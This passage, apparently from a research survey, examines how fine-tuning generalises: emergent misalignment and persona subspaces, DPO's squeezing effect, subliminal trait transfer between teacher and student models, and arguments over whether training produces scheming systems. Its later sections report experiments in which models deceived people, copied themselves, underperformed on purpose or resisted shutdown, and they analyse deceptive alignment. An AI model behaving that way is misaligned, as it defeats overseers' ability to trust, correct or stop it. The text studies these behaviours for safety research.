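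The best-known explanation is that the model already represents different kinds of author. People's traits tend to go together across subjects, so working out who is writing helps a model predict text. Insecure code offered without comment suggests a careless or malicious author, and fine-tuning on it makes the model write as that author everywhere. If the same code is for a security course, its author need not be careless or malicious. Nadaf contrasts this with an accumulation account, in which fine-tuning has broad effects because the gradients happen to alter directions used for many kinds of behaviour.

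If the persona account is right, something corresponding to the author should exist in the model before fine-tuning. To look for it, Nadaf had the model read the same response twice, once after a description of the speaker as reckless and once after a description of the speaker as cautious, so the difference in the model's activations reflected the description. Across four unrelated subjects, the main directions of this difference overlapped by an average of 0.51, compared with 0.0008 for random directions. Most of the shared part also lay outside the directions that distinguish writing styles.

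Nadaf fixed this subspace before training any misaligned model. Then, throughout fine-tuning on bad advice, he removed it from the activations h:

h′ = h − UUᵀh

where the columns of U are perpendicular directions of unit length that span the subspace. The table shows the result alongside two other interventions.

| Intervention on the subspace | Misaligned answers | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Removed from activations during fine-tuning | 0.0% | 27.7% with no removal, 27.5% with a random subspace removed |
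| Added to activations of the original model | Up to 45.4% | None with a random vector added |
| Removed from the weight gradient | 26.6% | 26.7% with no removal |

The first two results are strong evidence that the subspace helps cause broad misalignment in this model. A subspace that merely accompanied misalignment would not produce it when added to a model with no bad training. The evidence that broad misalignment depends on this subspace alone is weaker. When Nadaf removed the subspace from an already misaligned model, only 36% of the misalignment went away.

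We cannot derive from the interventions why training on bad advice should move the model along this subspace, or how far. Knowing that the subspace matters is also not enough to predict which interventions will work. Stopping the weights from changing along it had no effect (third row), possibly because weight changes outside the subspace in early layers can alter what later layers write into it.

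In another surprising result, which Nadaf describes, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) pushed a smaller model's activations away from a persona direction during fine-tuning, and misalignment rose from 24% to 51%. They suggest that training compensated for the push. Pushing against a direction had the opposite effect from removing it, even though the two methods sound similar.

The experiment also doesn't show whether the removal took away a tendency to misbehave or the ability to take on a bad character at all. Nadaf had decided beforehand that the score for the model's narrow skill, giving bad advice on the training subject, should stay within five points of its original value. Instead it fell from 0.902 to zero. The score comes from the same alignment scale as the misalignment rate, so anything that makes all answers look better will lower it.

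### Predictions that did not clearly succeed

The persona account's riskier prediction is that spreading the same number of bad examples across more subjects should increase the misalignment, because reckless advice on four subjects is stronger evidence of an author's character than the same amount on one. If the breadth of the misalignment is only a by-product, spreading the examples out might weaken it.

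Nadaf held the amount of training data fixed and found that models gave misaligned answers 26.9% of the time after training on four subjects, compared with an average of 15.4% after training on one. But the difference was not statistically reliable, and a mixture of two subjects, code and finance, reached 41.0%. A measure based on the log-probability of misaligned answers supported the prediction that spreading bad data across subjects increases misalignment, but the effect was much smaller than the threshold Nadaf had set in advance. The probability of aligned answers also rose, and when he took this into account, the result changed sign. His conclusion that the prediction holds therefore depends heavily on the choice of measure.

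A second prediction failed outright. The strongest version of the persona account implies that the original model's loss is almost flat along the persona directions, which would explain why so little training moves the model along them. Nadaf measured how the loss grows with distance x along each direction. Near an ordinary minimum, loss grows as x², and near a flatter one it grows as a higher power, such as x⁴. The measured power was 2.00, and the loss rose about seven times as steeply as in random directions.

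Nadaf thinks the results overall favour the persona account, partly because the push towards misalignment appears at the first training step. But gradient overlap always exists before training, so the accumulation account predicts the same thing. The accumulation account also fits the finding that harmless chat pushes towards misalignment, which Nadaf acknowledges he can't explain. The interventions are better evidence for a persona than the first-step measurements.

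### A broad solution that is easier to learn

Another explanation is that behaving badly everywhere is easier to learn than behaving badly on one subject. Zhang and colleagues cite Soligo and colleagues (2026), who found the general solution more efficient and more stable than the narrow one. On this view, ordinary training should seldom find the narrow solution unless something forces it to.

Zhang and colleagues tested this by varying the learning rate schedule while training a model on risky financial advice. They looked for runs that had learned the advice at least as well as others but scored higher for alignment on general questions. With at least 200 test questions, the largest advantage was between 1.5 and 4.1 points out of 100. No schedule led to a clearly narrower solution. The explanation predicts this result, but Zhang and colleagues note that all their runs may have ended up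 in the same region of the loss, which would mean they did not search very widely.

In the calculation for Brown and Young's agents, a feature with twice the saliency of another gained four times as much value, which shows how ease of learning could produce broad generalisation. If "bad advice" has a higher saliency in a language model than "bad medical advice", most of the change will go into the general feature. But this is a derivation only if someone measures the saliencies before training. Training both solutions to see which is easier to learn describes the inductive bias but doesn't explain where it comes from, or why a security course should make the broad solution harder to reach.

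### The model's prior

Fine-tuned models are misaligned on some questions but not others. A third explanation is that this pattern comes from the model's prior, meaning its tendencies before the narrow fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues compared the harmlessness scores of the fine-tuned models with those of the version that had only been pretrained. On the two larger sets of questions, the average correlation across questions was about 0.3, so the pretrained model's scores accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in the fine-tuned models' scores.

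The model's activations were more informative. Before the narrow fine-tuning, Zhang and colleagues recorded the activations as the model read each question. They projected them onto 150 random directions and fitted a linear formula to predict alignment scores after fine-tuning from the squared projections. On questions left out of the fit, the formula accounted for 20% to 50% of the variation in those scores.

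This regularity is real, but a developer couldn't use it before training a model, because Zhang and colleagues needed the fine-tuned model's scores on the other questions to fit the formula. The formula may also reflect the subject of a question, since some subjects give a model more opportunity to say something harmful. The prior can't be the whole explanation, because models that started out the same but were trained on different narrow data did badly on different questions.

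Zhang and colleagues also found that when the original model's activations for a question overlapped more with those for the training prompts, fine-tuning shifted the two in more similar directions. In a middle layer, a curve based on the overlap accounted for 84% of the variation in this similarity, compared with 3% for random directions. In the last layer, it accounted for only 26%. The middle-layer result resembles what the one-step formula would predict, with overlap in activations replacing overlap in gradients. However, it describes only how the activations move, so it doesn't show whether the answers get better or worse.

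All three explanations may be partly true, since a persona could be the easiest feature to learn and the prior could determine which questions bring it out. None of them derives a rate of misalignment from a description of a model and a data set.

### The decomposition of a fine-tuning update

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, offer a result with an actual derivation. They ask how one training step on prompt x changes the probabilities of all possible answers to another prompt x′. For answers of a single token, they show that

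Δ ln π(x′) ≈ −η N(x′) K(x′, x) G(x)

G is the push that the training method applies to the outputs for x. In ordinary fine-tuning it is the difference between the model's current probabilities and the desired answer, so it shrinks as the model learns. K is the gradient overlap between the outputs for the two prompts, and it converts the push on x into changes in the scores for x′. N keeps the probabilities adding up to 1, so an answer becomes less likely if its score rises by less than the average.

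The training method enters the formula directly only through G, while K depends on the network and the prompts. Ren's thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), extends the analysis to GRPO, where the reward affects the push. The separation between G and K explains in general terms why a theory of the reward alone can't predict generalisation. Applying the formula over many steps relies on relative influence staying stable, as mentioned earlier.

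The decomposition makes a surprising prediction about preference training. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), each example has a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, and training lowers the loss

−ln σ(β ln[π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)] − β ln[π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻)])

where σ is the logistic function, π₀ the starting policy and β a constant. This pushes the preferred answer up and the rejected answer down. Other researchers had already noticed that both often become less likely, which leaves the question of where the probability goes.

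Ren and Sutherland's answer is what they call the squeezing effect. Pushing down answer y⁻ changes the scores of the other answers too, and raises each in proportion to its current probability. For a small push of size s, the change for any other answer i is

Δ ln π(i) ≈ s [π(i) + π(y⁻) − Σ π(j)²]

where the sum runs over all answers. Only an answer whose probability is greater than Σ π(j)² − π(y⁻) gains. The table shows four possible answers before and after a push of size 1 against D, with the exact values for the last column.

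| Answer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 80.3% |
| B | 20% | 13.9% |
| C | 9% | 5.6% |
| D (rejected) | 1% | 0.2% |

D had only one percentage point to lose, but A gained more than ten, mostly from B and C. If B is the preferred answer, the upward push on it may not make up for its loss. According to the formula, squeezing is worst when the model is confident, which makes Σ π(j)² large, and the rejected answer is unlikely, which makes π(y⁻) small. Both raise the level that an answer's probability has to exceed for the answer to gain. Rejected answers are often unlikely because they come from a fixed collection that other models or people wrote.

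Ren and Sutherland proved the effect for a simple classifier and tested it on Pythia and Qwen models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. They trained the models on 5,000 examples and tracked the probabilities of many kinds of answer. During DPO, all the answers they tracked became less likely, including the preferred ones and rephrasings of them. The model's own top choices became much more likely, and their average log-probability rose from −113 to −63. These top choices need not be good answers, and they suggest this may be why models sometimes start repeating phrases.

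They also derived a counterintuitive remedy. If squeezing is worst when the rejected answer is unlikely, the model should first learn to produce both the rejected and the preferred answers, before DPO pushes the rejected ones down. This made the model slightly worse at first, with ChatGPT preferring its answers to the ordinary model's only 47% of the time. After four rounds of DPO, ChatGPT preferred it 69% of the time and Claude 60%. It was already known that both answers become less likely during DPO, but the remedy was a new prediction that could have failed.

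For ordinary fine-tuning, the decomposition implies that an update on one answer also makes similar answers more likely, and that this effect weakens as G shrinks. Ren and Sutherland found that rephrasings of a training answer became more likely at first and then less likely, while scrambled versions became less likely throughout. The probability of responding to one question with the answer to another training question kept rising, which may be why a fine-tuned model sometimes answers one question with facts that belong to another.

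The experiments also show why K is hard to guess. Training on one text written by ChatGPT raised the probability of other texts by ChatGPT, however much their meanings differed. The network can therefore treat two answers as similar for reasons a reader would not notice. Nobody can use the decomposition to predict emergent misalignment either, because the only known way to find the overlap between insecure code and praise for dictators is to measure it.

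### Subliminal learning

In one case, theorists can determine the sign of a side effect without measuring the overlap. Alex Cloud and colleagues (2025) gave a "teacher" model a preference for a particular animal and had it generate data that never mentioned the animal, such as number sequences. A "student" trained on this data acquired the preference, an effect they named subliminal learning. They also proved a theorem about why this happens when teacher and student start with the same weights.

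The main step is short enough to give for a model with a single output f. Let both models start at θ₀, let L be a loss that measures how far a model is from having the trait, and let d = −∇L be the direction that lowers it fastest. The teacher takes a small step εd. For an unrelated input x, write g for the gradient of f(x). The teacher's output on x has then changed by

ε (g · d)

The student, still at θ₀, takes a gradient step to match the new output:

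Δθ = η ε (g · d) g

This changes the student's own trait loss by

ΔL ≈ −d · Δθ = −η ε (g · d)²

A square can't be negative, so imitating the teacher on any input moves the student towards the trait or leaves it where it was. For example, if d = (1, 2) and g = (1, −1), then g · d = −1 and the student moves in the direction (−1, 1). The first parameter moves the wrong way, but the net movement along d is still positive (−1 + 2 = 1). If g = (2, −1), then g · d is zero and the student doesn't move. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for networks with several outputs, using the gradient overlap of their shared layers.

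If the student starts from different parameters, the argument no longer holds. The gap between the two models' outputs then also reflects all their other differences, and the student has its own gradients g′ and d′. The trait loss changes by −η × gap × (g′ · d′), which can be positive or negative.

The theorem doesn't rule out transfer in this case, because it shows only that a shared start is sufficient. Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models with independent starting weights, which encouraged the view that a shared start is also necessary. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that it is necessary because the student has to trace patterns in the data back to the same biases that produced them.

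In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested the condition with small language models that differed in known ways. They trained students on number sequences and measured each student's probability of naming the target animal. They compared this with the probability for control students, which were trained on numbers from a teacher without the preference. The table gives the results for Pythia models. Its last column covers only the students whose probability exceeded that of every control.

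| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial weights, different order of pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different in both | 19% | 0.8 points |

The theorem requires the teacher and student to have the same weights when they begin to diverge. Pretraining on the same data in a different order leads to different weights, so only the first row meets this condition. Transfer was far stronger there, as the theorem suggests, but it also occurred in the other rows more often than expected by chance. In a second family of models, OLMo, the median was 9.6 points for the same model and between 2.1 and 3.4 for the rest. In these models, therefore, shared starting weights greatly help transfer but are not necessary for it.

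Transfer without a shared starting point needs another explanation, and Tang and colleagues found what may be part of one. They replaced every number in the training sequences with a random draw, preserving only how often the teacher used each number. Students that shared the teacher's starting point still acquired 40% to 92% of the original effect in Pythia models and 5% to 36% in OLMo models. Part of the signal is therefore in the number frequencies, which a student with a different starting point might also be able to use.

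Tang and colleagues saw broader transfer, in 26 of 30 pairings of different models, when the student learned from the teacher's full list of probabilities for each next token. These results are weaker evidence about the theorem, because the list includes probabilities for animal names even when the text mentions no animals. When the researchers left those names out of a version of this training, transfer from a smaller Pythia model to a larger one almost vanished.

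Other work has used interventions to study subliminal learning, as Nadaf did with emergent misalignment. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that removing a single direction from a student's activations eliminated nearly all of the effect. This identifies what carries the preference, but doesn't explain why training on numbers moves the student along that direction. The theorem explains this, at least for the first training step, when the student starts from the same weights as the teacher.

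The proof does not apply after that step, because the student is no longer at θ₀, but actual training takes many steps. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) therefore treats the theorem as a local result, which need not hold once the models have moved far from their shared starting point.

*Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) examined the later steps of training in a small network that recognises handwritten digits. The network had ten outputs for the digits and three extra ones with no meaning. The teacher learned to classify digits, and a student with the same initial weights learned only to match the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise. The student classified 55.3% of digits correctly without training on any, compared with about 10% by guessing.

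At each step, Kitkana and Arora compared the gradient the student was following with the gradient that would have improved its digit classification. The two were almost perpendicular, with an average cosine of only 0.0075, but their overlap was positive on 78% of steps. To find out whether this slight tilt mattered, the researchers subtracted it whenever it was positive:

g̃ = g − [(g · t) / ‖t‖²] t

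where g is the imitation gradient and t the gradient for classifying digits. The student matched the extra outputs as well as before, but its accuracy on digits fell to 10.1%.

Here the derivation had indicated which component to remove, so the experiment tested a stated mechanism. Subtracting that component removed the trait without harming the task the student was training on. Another remedy, which kept the student's extra outputs close to their original values early in training, reduced the overlap only temporarily and left the accuracy at 49.0%. Subtraction requires the gradient for the trait itself, however, so developers could use it as a safeguard only against a trait they already knew how to measure.

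## Arguments from analogy, counting and past incidents

Kitkana and Arora could remove a trait from their network because they knew which trait to look for and could calculate its gradient. Nobody can do that for the aims of AI systems that don't exist yet. When optimists and pessimists argue about those aims, both usually rely on a comparison with evolution, a count of the goals that training might produce, or the behaviour of present systems.

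### The evolution analogy

Natural selection favours genes that leave more copies of themselves, including copies carried by relatives, and biologists call success at this inclusive genetic fitness. If natural selection is a kind of training, fitness is its target, yet hardly anyone aims at it. People want sex and sweet food because these helped their ancestors leave descendants, and they still want them now that contraception and ice cream have removed that benefit. Yudkowsky told Ngo that there were only two major examples of general optimisation to learn from. He concludes that gradient descent won't instil its target in an AI system either.

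Yudkowsky expects gradient descent to produce something stranger than evolution did. Evolution could shape the brain only through the genome, a narrow channel for information, and he thinks this pushed it towards simple solutions. Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher who disagrees with him on most of this, sees no particular reason to expect a difference, since gradient descent also has a strong bias towards simple functions.

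Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use the analogy again in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a reply to the book, objects that they neither state their premises clearly nor offer a theory that data could refute.

The missing premises are that several motives earn equally high scores in training, that training produces one the designers didn't intend, and that circumstances later change so that this motive and the intended one lead to different actions. The CoinRun agents that ran past the coin show that all of this can happen in a neural network. But the human case is a single outcome of a different process, so it can't show how often training produces an unintended motive, or which one.

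### What evolution and gradient descent change

Pope's main objection is that evolution and gradient descent act on different things. He divides a learner into three levels.

| Level | Humans | AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Sets up the learning process | Genome | Training code |
| Stores what the learner has learned | Connections between neurons | Weights |
| Applies it to the present situation | Neural activity | Activations |

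Evolution changes the genome, which doesn't pass on the skills and values a person acquires, so each generation has to learn them again. Gradient descent, by contrast, changes the weights, where a network stores what it has learned.

The analogy compares ancestral and modern humans, who are two sets of learners with much the same genome but different experiences. The question about AI is how a single trained network will act in situations it was not trained on. Pope expects behavior to differ more between two learners with different training data than between two situations faced by the same learner, so he thinks the analogy makes AI systems look less predictable than they are.

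Ancestral humans never learned to like or avoid ice cream, because it didn't exist. Modern people like it because they have eaten it and found it rewarding. According to Pope, the only lesson for AI training is that a learner tends to repeat what earned it a reward, and developers can avoid rewarding behaviour they don't want.

He also points out that early humans had no concept of inclusive genetic fitness, so evolution had no way to make them want it. The AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith makes the same point and contrasts early humans with language models, which learn what people mean by "honesty" and "helpfulness" in their first stage of training. A model can understand these concepts without caring about them, but Carlsmith thinks that learning them so early makes them more likely to shape what the model ends up pursuing.

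Pope's objection is a good reason not to treat human history as a test of how trained networks generalise, but it doesn't show that gradient descent instils its target. Gradient descent adjusted the CoinRun agents' weights directly, and they still learned to run to the right. That experiment is a better starting point for pessimists, although it is also more encouraging than the evolution example, because moving the coin in a few training levels largely fixed the problem.

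### A designer who comes back later

Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, agrees with Pope that evolution is too different from AI training to support detailed conclusions. He tries to keep the useful part of the analogy by replacing evolution with a designer whose position is closer to an AI developer's.

In his story, a minor goddess called Ev designs human beings 100,000 years ago and wants them to have high genetic fitness. She gives them a powerful learning algorithm and innate drives, such as a liking for sweetness and an aversion to pain. She tests the design in the Africa of that time and adjusts it until people behave as she wants. Then she leaves and comes back in 2025.

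Ev gave people curiosity so that they would explore their surroundings, but she finds them indoors playing video games. They also take drugs to change the appetite and attention she designed. People are still born with much the same brains as when she left, but they have invented things she never considered when she chose their drives.

We can turn the food example into a small derivation. Suppose that every food in Ev's test is as nutritious as it is sweet, and that the best one scores 6 on both scales. A person who chooses food by sweetness will pick that one and get the most nutrition available. If someone then invents a food that scores 10 for sweetness and 1 for nutrition, that person will switch to it, and their nutrition will fall from 6 to 1. The fall follows from two premises, that people choose food by sweetness and that the new food exists. Ev could have checked the first before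 she left, but the second depended on what her creations would invent.

Byrnes thinks that humans could surprise Ev so badly because they generate new ideas, judge which ones make sense, and keep building on the good ones without any fixed limit. Writing soon after the first reasoning models appeared, he thought that no public AI model did all three to a significant degree, though he added that this might already be out of date. An AI system that did all three would keep giving itself new options, and its developers couldn't have tested how its motives applied to those options.

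The writers Jacob Cannell and Katja Grace have argued that evolution succeeded with humans, so there is less to worry about. Byrnes replies that this depends on what Ev wanted. He claims only that she would be surprised if people replaced their DNA with an artificial substitute. She might be pleased or horrified, and nothing in her original design would settle which.

The largest difference between Ev and an AI developer is that Ev went away, whereas developers can supervise a system while it runs, inspect its internal workings and correct it. Byrnes accepts that this matters a good deal, but he doubts that people can keep up with a system that is discovering things on its own. He thinks we can neither assume that such a system would keep its original motives nor rule it out, and says he would want to know more about the algorithm and how developers trained it. A derivation would need the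 same information. It would have to start from a particular reward and a tested account of how motives form from it, and the story of Ev includes neither.

### Counting possible goals

Writers on AI risk use "scheming" to mean behaving well in training to pursue other aims later. A system with almost any long-term goal might have reason to scheme, since training could otherwise change that goal.

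Carlsmith examines the case for expecting scheming in a report. In what he calls the strict counting argument, a system that isn't scheming needs fairly specific goals to earn high reward, whereas a schemer can have nearly any long-term goal, because it behaves well for strategic reasons. There are therefore more possible schemers, and, other things being equal, we should expect training to produce one. Carlsmith puts more trust in a "hazy" version, though he admits it isn't especially principled. On this version, there seem to be many ways for a model to end up scheming, so the possibility deserves substantial weight.

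Evan Hubinger, who calls the same behaviour deceptive alignment, gives a more detailed argument in his talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?*. He imagines training so varied that only a system that fully understands what its designers want can do well. Three kinds of system would then behave perfectly: one that wants the same things as the designers, one that wants to find out what the designers want and do it, and one that wants something else and behaves well so that training will leave it alone. All three behave identically in training, so which one training finds depends on inductive bias. The same is true when an image classifier learns from blue examples of one shape and red examples of another. In Hubinger's example, the classifier always goes by colour, although going by shape would earn the same score.

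Hubinger then considers two ways inductive bias might work. In the first, the outcome depends on the order in which a network learns things. To share the designers' aims, the network would have to get them exactly right before it learned that it was in training. Hubinger thinks this is unlikely, because training improves whatever raises the score most at the time, and a rough version of the aims is good enough for a while. A system that tries to find out what the designers want needs a reliable way to identify the designers. He compares it to a duckling that follows the first thing it sees, which goes wrong if that thing is a person. A schemer avoids both difficulties because it can keep whatever goal it has.

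In his other scenario, training finds the simplest system that fits the data, whatever route it takes. *Distillation of How Likely is Deceptive Alignment* summarises his conclusion that deceptive systems are simpler and so have an advantage, although they need more computation. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* argues that, because of this extra computation, a bias towards systems that are fast as well as simple would probably work against deception.

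### The same count applied to generalisation

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, object that the same reasoning would show that neural networks never generalise. A network has to compute a fairly specific function to do well on new data, whereas one that only memorises its training data can do anything on other inputs. There are therefore more possible networks that memorise than generalise, so by this reasoning training should find one that memorises.

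A small example shows how strong the prediction is. Suppose a rule sorts 20 cases into "yes" and "no", and a network is trained on the correct answers for ten of them. 1,024 (2¹⁰) possible rules fit those ten answers. Only one of them gets all ten remaining cases right, and only 11 get at least nine right. If training picked one of the 1,024 rules at random, the network would have about a 1% chance of getting at least nine of the remaining cases right.

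Belrose and Pope give a real example in which a network learned to add four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums, and the network trained on 992 problems. The number of functions that fit those problems is

19,999^(100,000,000 − 992)

which has more than 430 million digits. The proportion that gets even half of the remaining problems right is too small for ordinary mathematical software to calculate. Yet networks trained on this task do generalise to problems they haven't seen.

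Networks can represent bad functions, which fit the training data but fail on new data. Belrose and Pope cite an experiment by Tom Goldstein and colleagues that shows this. The researchers added a term to the loss that rewarded networks for doing badly on extra examples. The resulting networks fitted the training data almost perfectly, but did no better than chance on new data. In one comparison, the bad networks scored below 53% on a test where guessing would score 50%, while the network from ordinary training scored 98.5%. The bad networks' weights were often close to those that ordinary training finds, so ordinary training reached good solutions even though bad ones were nearby.

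Turner, who developed the same objection from a draft of their essay, concludes that nobody can use function counts to predict what training will produce. Hubinger agrees, but says he never meant to count functions.

### Which possibilities should count equally?

To turn a count into a probability, you have to decide which possibilities to treat as equally likely. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) uses Bertrand's paradox to illustrate this. The paradox involves an equilateral triangle with its corners on a circle, and a random straight line drawn across the circle from edge to edge. The probability that the line is longer than a side of the triangle depends on how the line is chosen. It is 1/3 if you choose the line's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if you choose a random distance from the centre along a radius, and 1/4 if you choose the line's midpoint at random inside the circle.

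Hubinger and others reply that, for networks, we should count ways of building a system. Different settings of the weights can compute the same function, and simple functions tend to have more settings. Suppose the network in the 20-case example has 20 on–off switches instead of weights. The correct rule needs five switches in particular positions and leaves the other 15 free, so 2¹⁵ = 32,768 settings produce it. Each of the 1,023 wrong rules needs 15 switches in particular positions, so 2⁵ = 32 settings produce each one, and 32,736 settings produce a wrong rule. A random setting that fits the training data therefore gives the correct rule about half the time, whereas counting rules gave it one chance in 1,024.

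Counting settings can thus predict that networks generalise. This answers the charge that every counting argument predicts the opposite, but it also changes the argument about scheming. Suppose that each extra bit needed to write down a system halves its probability. A system with the intended aim needs a bits to specify it. A schemer needs m bits for the strategy of behaving well until training ends, after which any goal will do. Since the probabilities of all the possible goals add up to about 1, the comparison is

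(all schemers) / (systems with the intended aim) = 2^(a − m)

The number of possible goals no longer affects the comparison. If the aim takes 30 bits, schemers are about 1,000 times as likely when the strategy takes 20 bits, and about one-thousandth as likely when it takes 40.

Much of the dispute can be restated as a disagreement about the sizes of m and a, which nobody has measured. In a comment on the essay by Belrose and Pope, a defender of the counting argument says that a powerful system must already be able to plan and deceive, so it needs little extra to scheme, which makes m small. Carlsmith's point about early concepts suggests that a might be small too, because a language model that already represents helpfulness only needs to connect that concept to its behaviour.

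Gradient descent also isn't guaranteed to follow this measure. One of the essay's authors objects that training adjusts the weights of a fixed-size network rather than searching through programs of different lengths. Hubinger answers that he can easily adapt the calculation to fixed-size programs, but accepts that few people have written up formal analyses of this kind.

The most relevant evidence comes from Chris Mingard and colleagues, whose method Hubinger describes in his talk. They compared two probabilities for the function a network ends up with. One is the probability that gradient descent finds it. The other is the probability of getting it by drawing random starting weights over and over and keeping only draws that already fit the training data. If V(f) is the share of random starting weights that compute function f, this second probability is

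P(f | data) = V(f) / Σ V(g)

where the sum runs over every function g that fits the data. The two probabilities turned out to be similar, though not identical. Hubinger takes this to mean that the inductive bias of deep learning comes mostly from how functions are spread over the possible weights, and only slightly from the route that gradient descent takes.

A counting argument needs a measure like this, which researchers have compared with actual training. To apply it to scheming, Turner says, someone would have to estimate how much of the space of possible weights produces schemers, and according to him Hubinger agrees that nobody understands that space well enough. Fine-tuning also starts from the weights that pretraining produced, which are far from random. Hubinger reports evidence that the path training takes can affect the resulting model. When researchers fine-tuned the language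 model BERT several times on the same data, some of the resulting models generalised in the same way and others quite differently.

The discussion of *Counting arguments in AI safety* illustrates how much the process that produces a system matters. The author supposes that, among all the DNA sequences that could produce a creature at least as intelligent as a mouse, very few would give it legs. Someone who knew only this would expect intelligent animals to be legless, but evolution repeatedly produces legs. One commenter who defends counting arguments accepts much of this. He gives a random network an extremely small chance of being both superintelligent and friendly, but thinks that pretraining and later training raise that chance enormously, and that almost all the work is in finding out by how much.

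### Confidence that scheming will not happen

Belrose and Pope put the probability that scheming emerges spontaneously in future systems at perhaps 0.1% or less. Their objections to the counting argument don't support so low a figure, because even if that argument fails, the probability of scheming still depends on the other evidence.

Belrose and Pope also point out that networks have a bias towards functions whose output changes little when the input changes, while a schemer would have to change its behaviour dramatically on a subtle sign that it could get away with it. This is a relevant premise about training, but the bias doesn't rule out large changes in behaviour, since removing one description from the prompt nearly ended the hacking in *Countdown-Code*. They also draw an analogy with the brain, whose language areas don't pretend to process language in pursuit of a hidden objective,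 but they give no more reason to think that the similarity matters than Yudkowsky gives for his analogy with evolution.

A further argument is that "goal" is just a convenient description of patterns in behaviour, so there may be no separate goals inside a network to count. Belrose and Pope imagine hospital software that asks a language model for many possible plans for an operation and picks the one that a classifier rates least likely to lead to a malpractice suit. They expect a more thorough search to find plans that fool the classifier, such as telling the staff to clean the operating room forever and never operate, rather than cunning plans such as blackmailing the hospital into cancelling all surgery. The example shows that searching harder for a high score need not make a system pursue an aim intelligently. It is less clear that a system which reasons in words about its goals would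 resemble a classifier trained on old hospital plans.

Turner limits his claim more carefully. He finds it implausible that pretraining followed by light fine-tuning on human feedback will produce a schemer, and another researcher who broadly agreed with him put the probability at around 5%. Turner excludes training that deliberately makes a system act as an autonomous agent. He also excludes extensive reinforcement learning on long tasks, which he accepts could be more dangerous.

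### Good behaviour so far

Optimists can also argue from experience that later systems will probably behave acceptably in situations their training didn't cover, because present systems mostly do. Pope similarly argues that past advances in capability have usually worked well with existing ways of training models to behave, and he expects future advances to do the same.

Carlsmith gives a more qualified version. He is impressed that fairly basic fine-tuning has produced models whose good behaviour carries over, imperfectly, to new kinds of input. He hopes this will remain true until AI systems can do a large share of the research needed to make their successors safe. He thinks such a system could be safe enough without human-like motives if it follows instructions and refuses opportunities to act against its developers. He compares this to image classifiers, which make mistakes no person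 would make but can still be reliable enough for practical use.

He also objects that some pessimists count misbehaviour, such as that of Bing's chatbot "Sydney", as evidence that alignment is hard, but don't count the lack of more such incidents as evidence that it is easy. Suppose that a model has a 60% chance of a serious incident if alignment is hard and a 30% chance if it is easy. An incident then doubles the odds that alignment is hard. By the same reasoning, a model without an incident multiplies those odds by 0.4/0.7, which lowers them by about 43%.

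But the same calculation shows a weakness in the optimistic argument. If a schemer would behave as well as an honest system until it had a real opportunity, a good record is equally likely from either. The ratio is then 1, and any number of well-behaved models leaves the odds unchanged. Good behaviour is evidence against forms of misalignment that would already be visible, but many people worry about forms that wouldn't be.

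Sampling sets another limit. If a model completes 3,000 independent tasks without serious harm, a developer can be about 95% confident that its rate of harm on tasks of that kind is below 0.1%. That still allows up to 1,000 harmful outcomes per million tasks, and the bound doesn't apply to tasks of a different kind. Judging whether future tasks are of the same kind raises the reference class problem again.

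Byrnes thinks that if the dangerous change comes when systems start to learn without limit on their own, we can learn little about it from tests on systems that can't do this. In a discussion with him, one commenter replied that progress will probably be gradual. If each model is only 10% more capable than the last, methods that work on one should mostly work on the next, and developers can correct problems as they appear. Byrnes agrees that the change need not be sudden, but he points out that humans went from stone tools to nuclear weapons with much the same brains, so a system's abilities can grow a great deal without anyone building a larger one.

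Developers could test the gradual view by predicting each new model's behaviour from earlier ones before they measure it. If the predictions kept succeeding, the optimistic induction would become a fitted law, with a known range and some warning when it began to fail. Belrose and Pope cite one such regularity, found by John Miller and colleagues, in which performance in training predicts performance on test data even when the test data look fairly different. But that result is about accuracy, and test accuracy doesn't explain why a system behaves well. To make the induction a derivation, researchers would also need to know which features of training produce the good behaviour and show that the next system shares them.

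Carlsmith calls it premature to take casual comfort from the record, and he considers it extremely dangerous to rely on strange motives to stop systems smarter than people from seeking power. By his account, he was about to join Anthropic when he wrote this, but was speaking only for himself.

### What the record of an incident can show

When an AI system does something harmful, investigators can often recover what it did and wrote, and in what order. A detailed record can rule out some explanations. For example, if a system tried the permitted route many times before it broke a rule, it probably didn't set out to break the rule.

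Motives are harder to establish. Carlsmith reviews experiments in which models deceived people, tried to copy themselves elsewhere, underperformed on purpose or resisted being shut down. He finds they mostly did so for reasons a person could recognise. Some were trying to be helpful, prevent harm or finish the task, and others had slipped into a different persona. But he allows that several of these results also fit an intrinsic drive for power or survival. He hasn't yet seen a troubling case in which a model went rogue to pursue a truly strange long-term goal, though he warns that this could change quickly.

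Written reasoning helps to separate these readings, but usually not decisively. Suppose investigators think there is a 20% chance that a system was trying to get a high score and an 80% chance that it was only trying to finish its task. They then find that it wrote, "I need to know how this will be graded." If a score-seeking system would write this 80% of the time and a task-focused one 40% of the time, the chance that it was seeking a high score rises to 33%, so the task-focused reading is still twice as likely. The calculation also assumes that what the system writes reflects what guides its behavior, which investigators can't take for granted. Apollo Research and OpenAI published examples of such reasoning in their work on scheming, some of which Carlsmith finds creepy and alien, and he considers it an open question how to interpret them.

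A record of the incident is even weaker evidence about which part of training was responsible. The behaviour might have come from stories in the pretraining text, rewards for similar conduct in reinforcement learning, or an unusual instruction in the prompt. Any of these could produce the same actions and text. The record comes from one system with one history, so it contains no comparison that could distinguish these causes.

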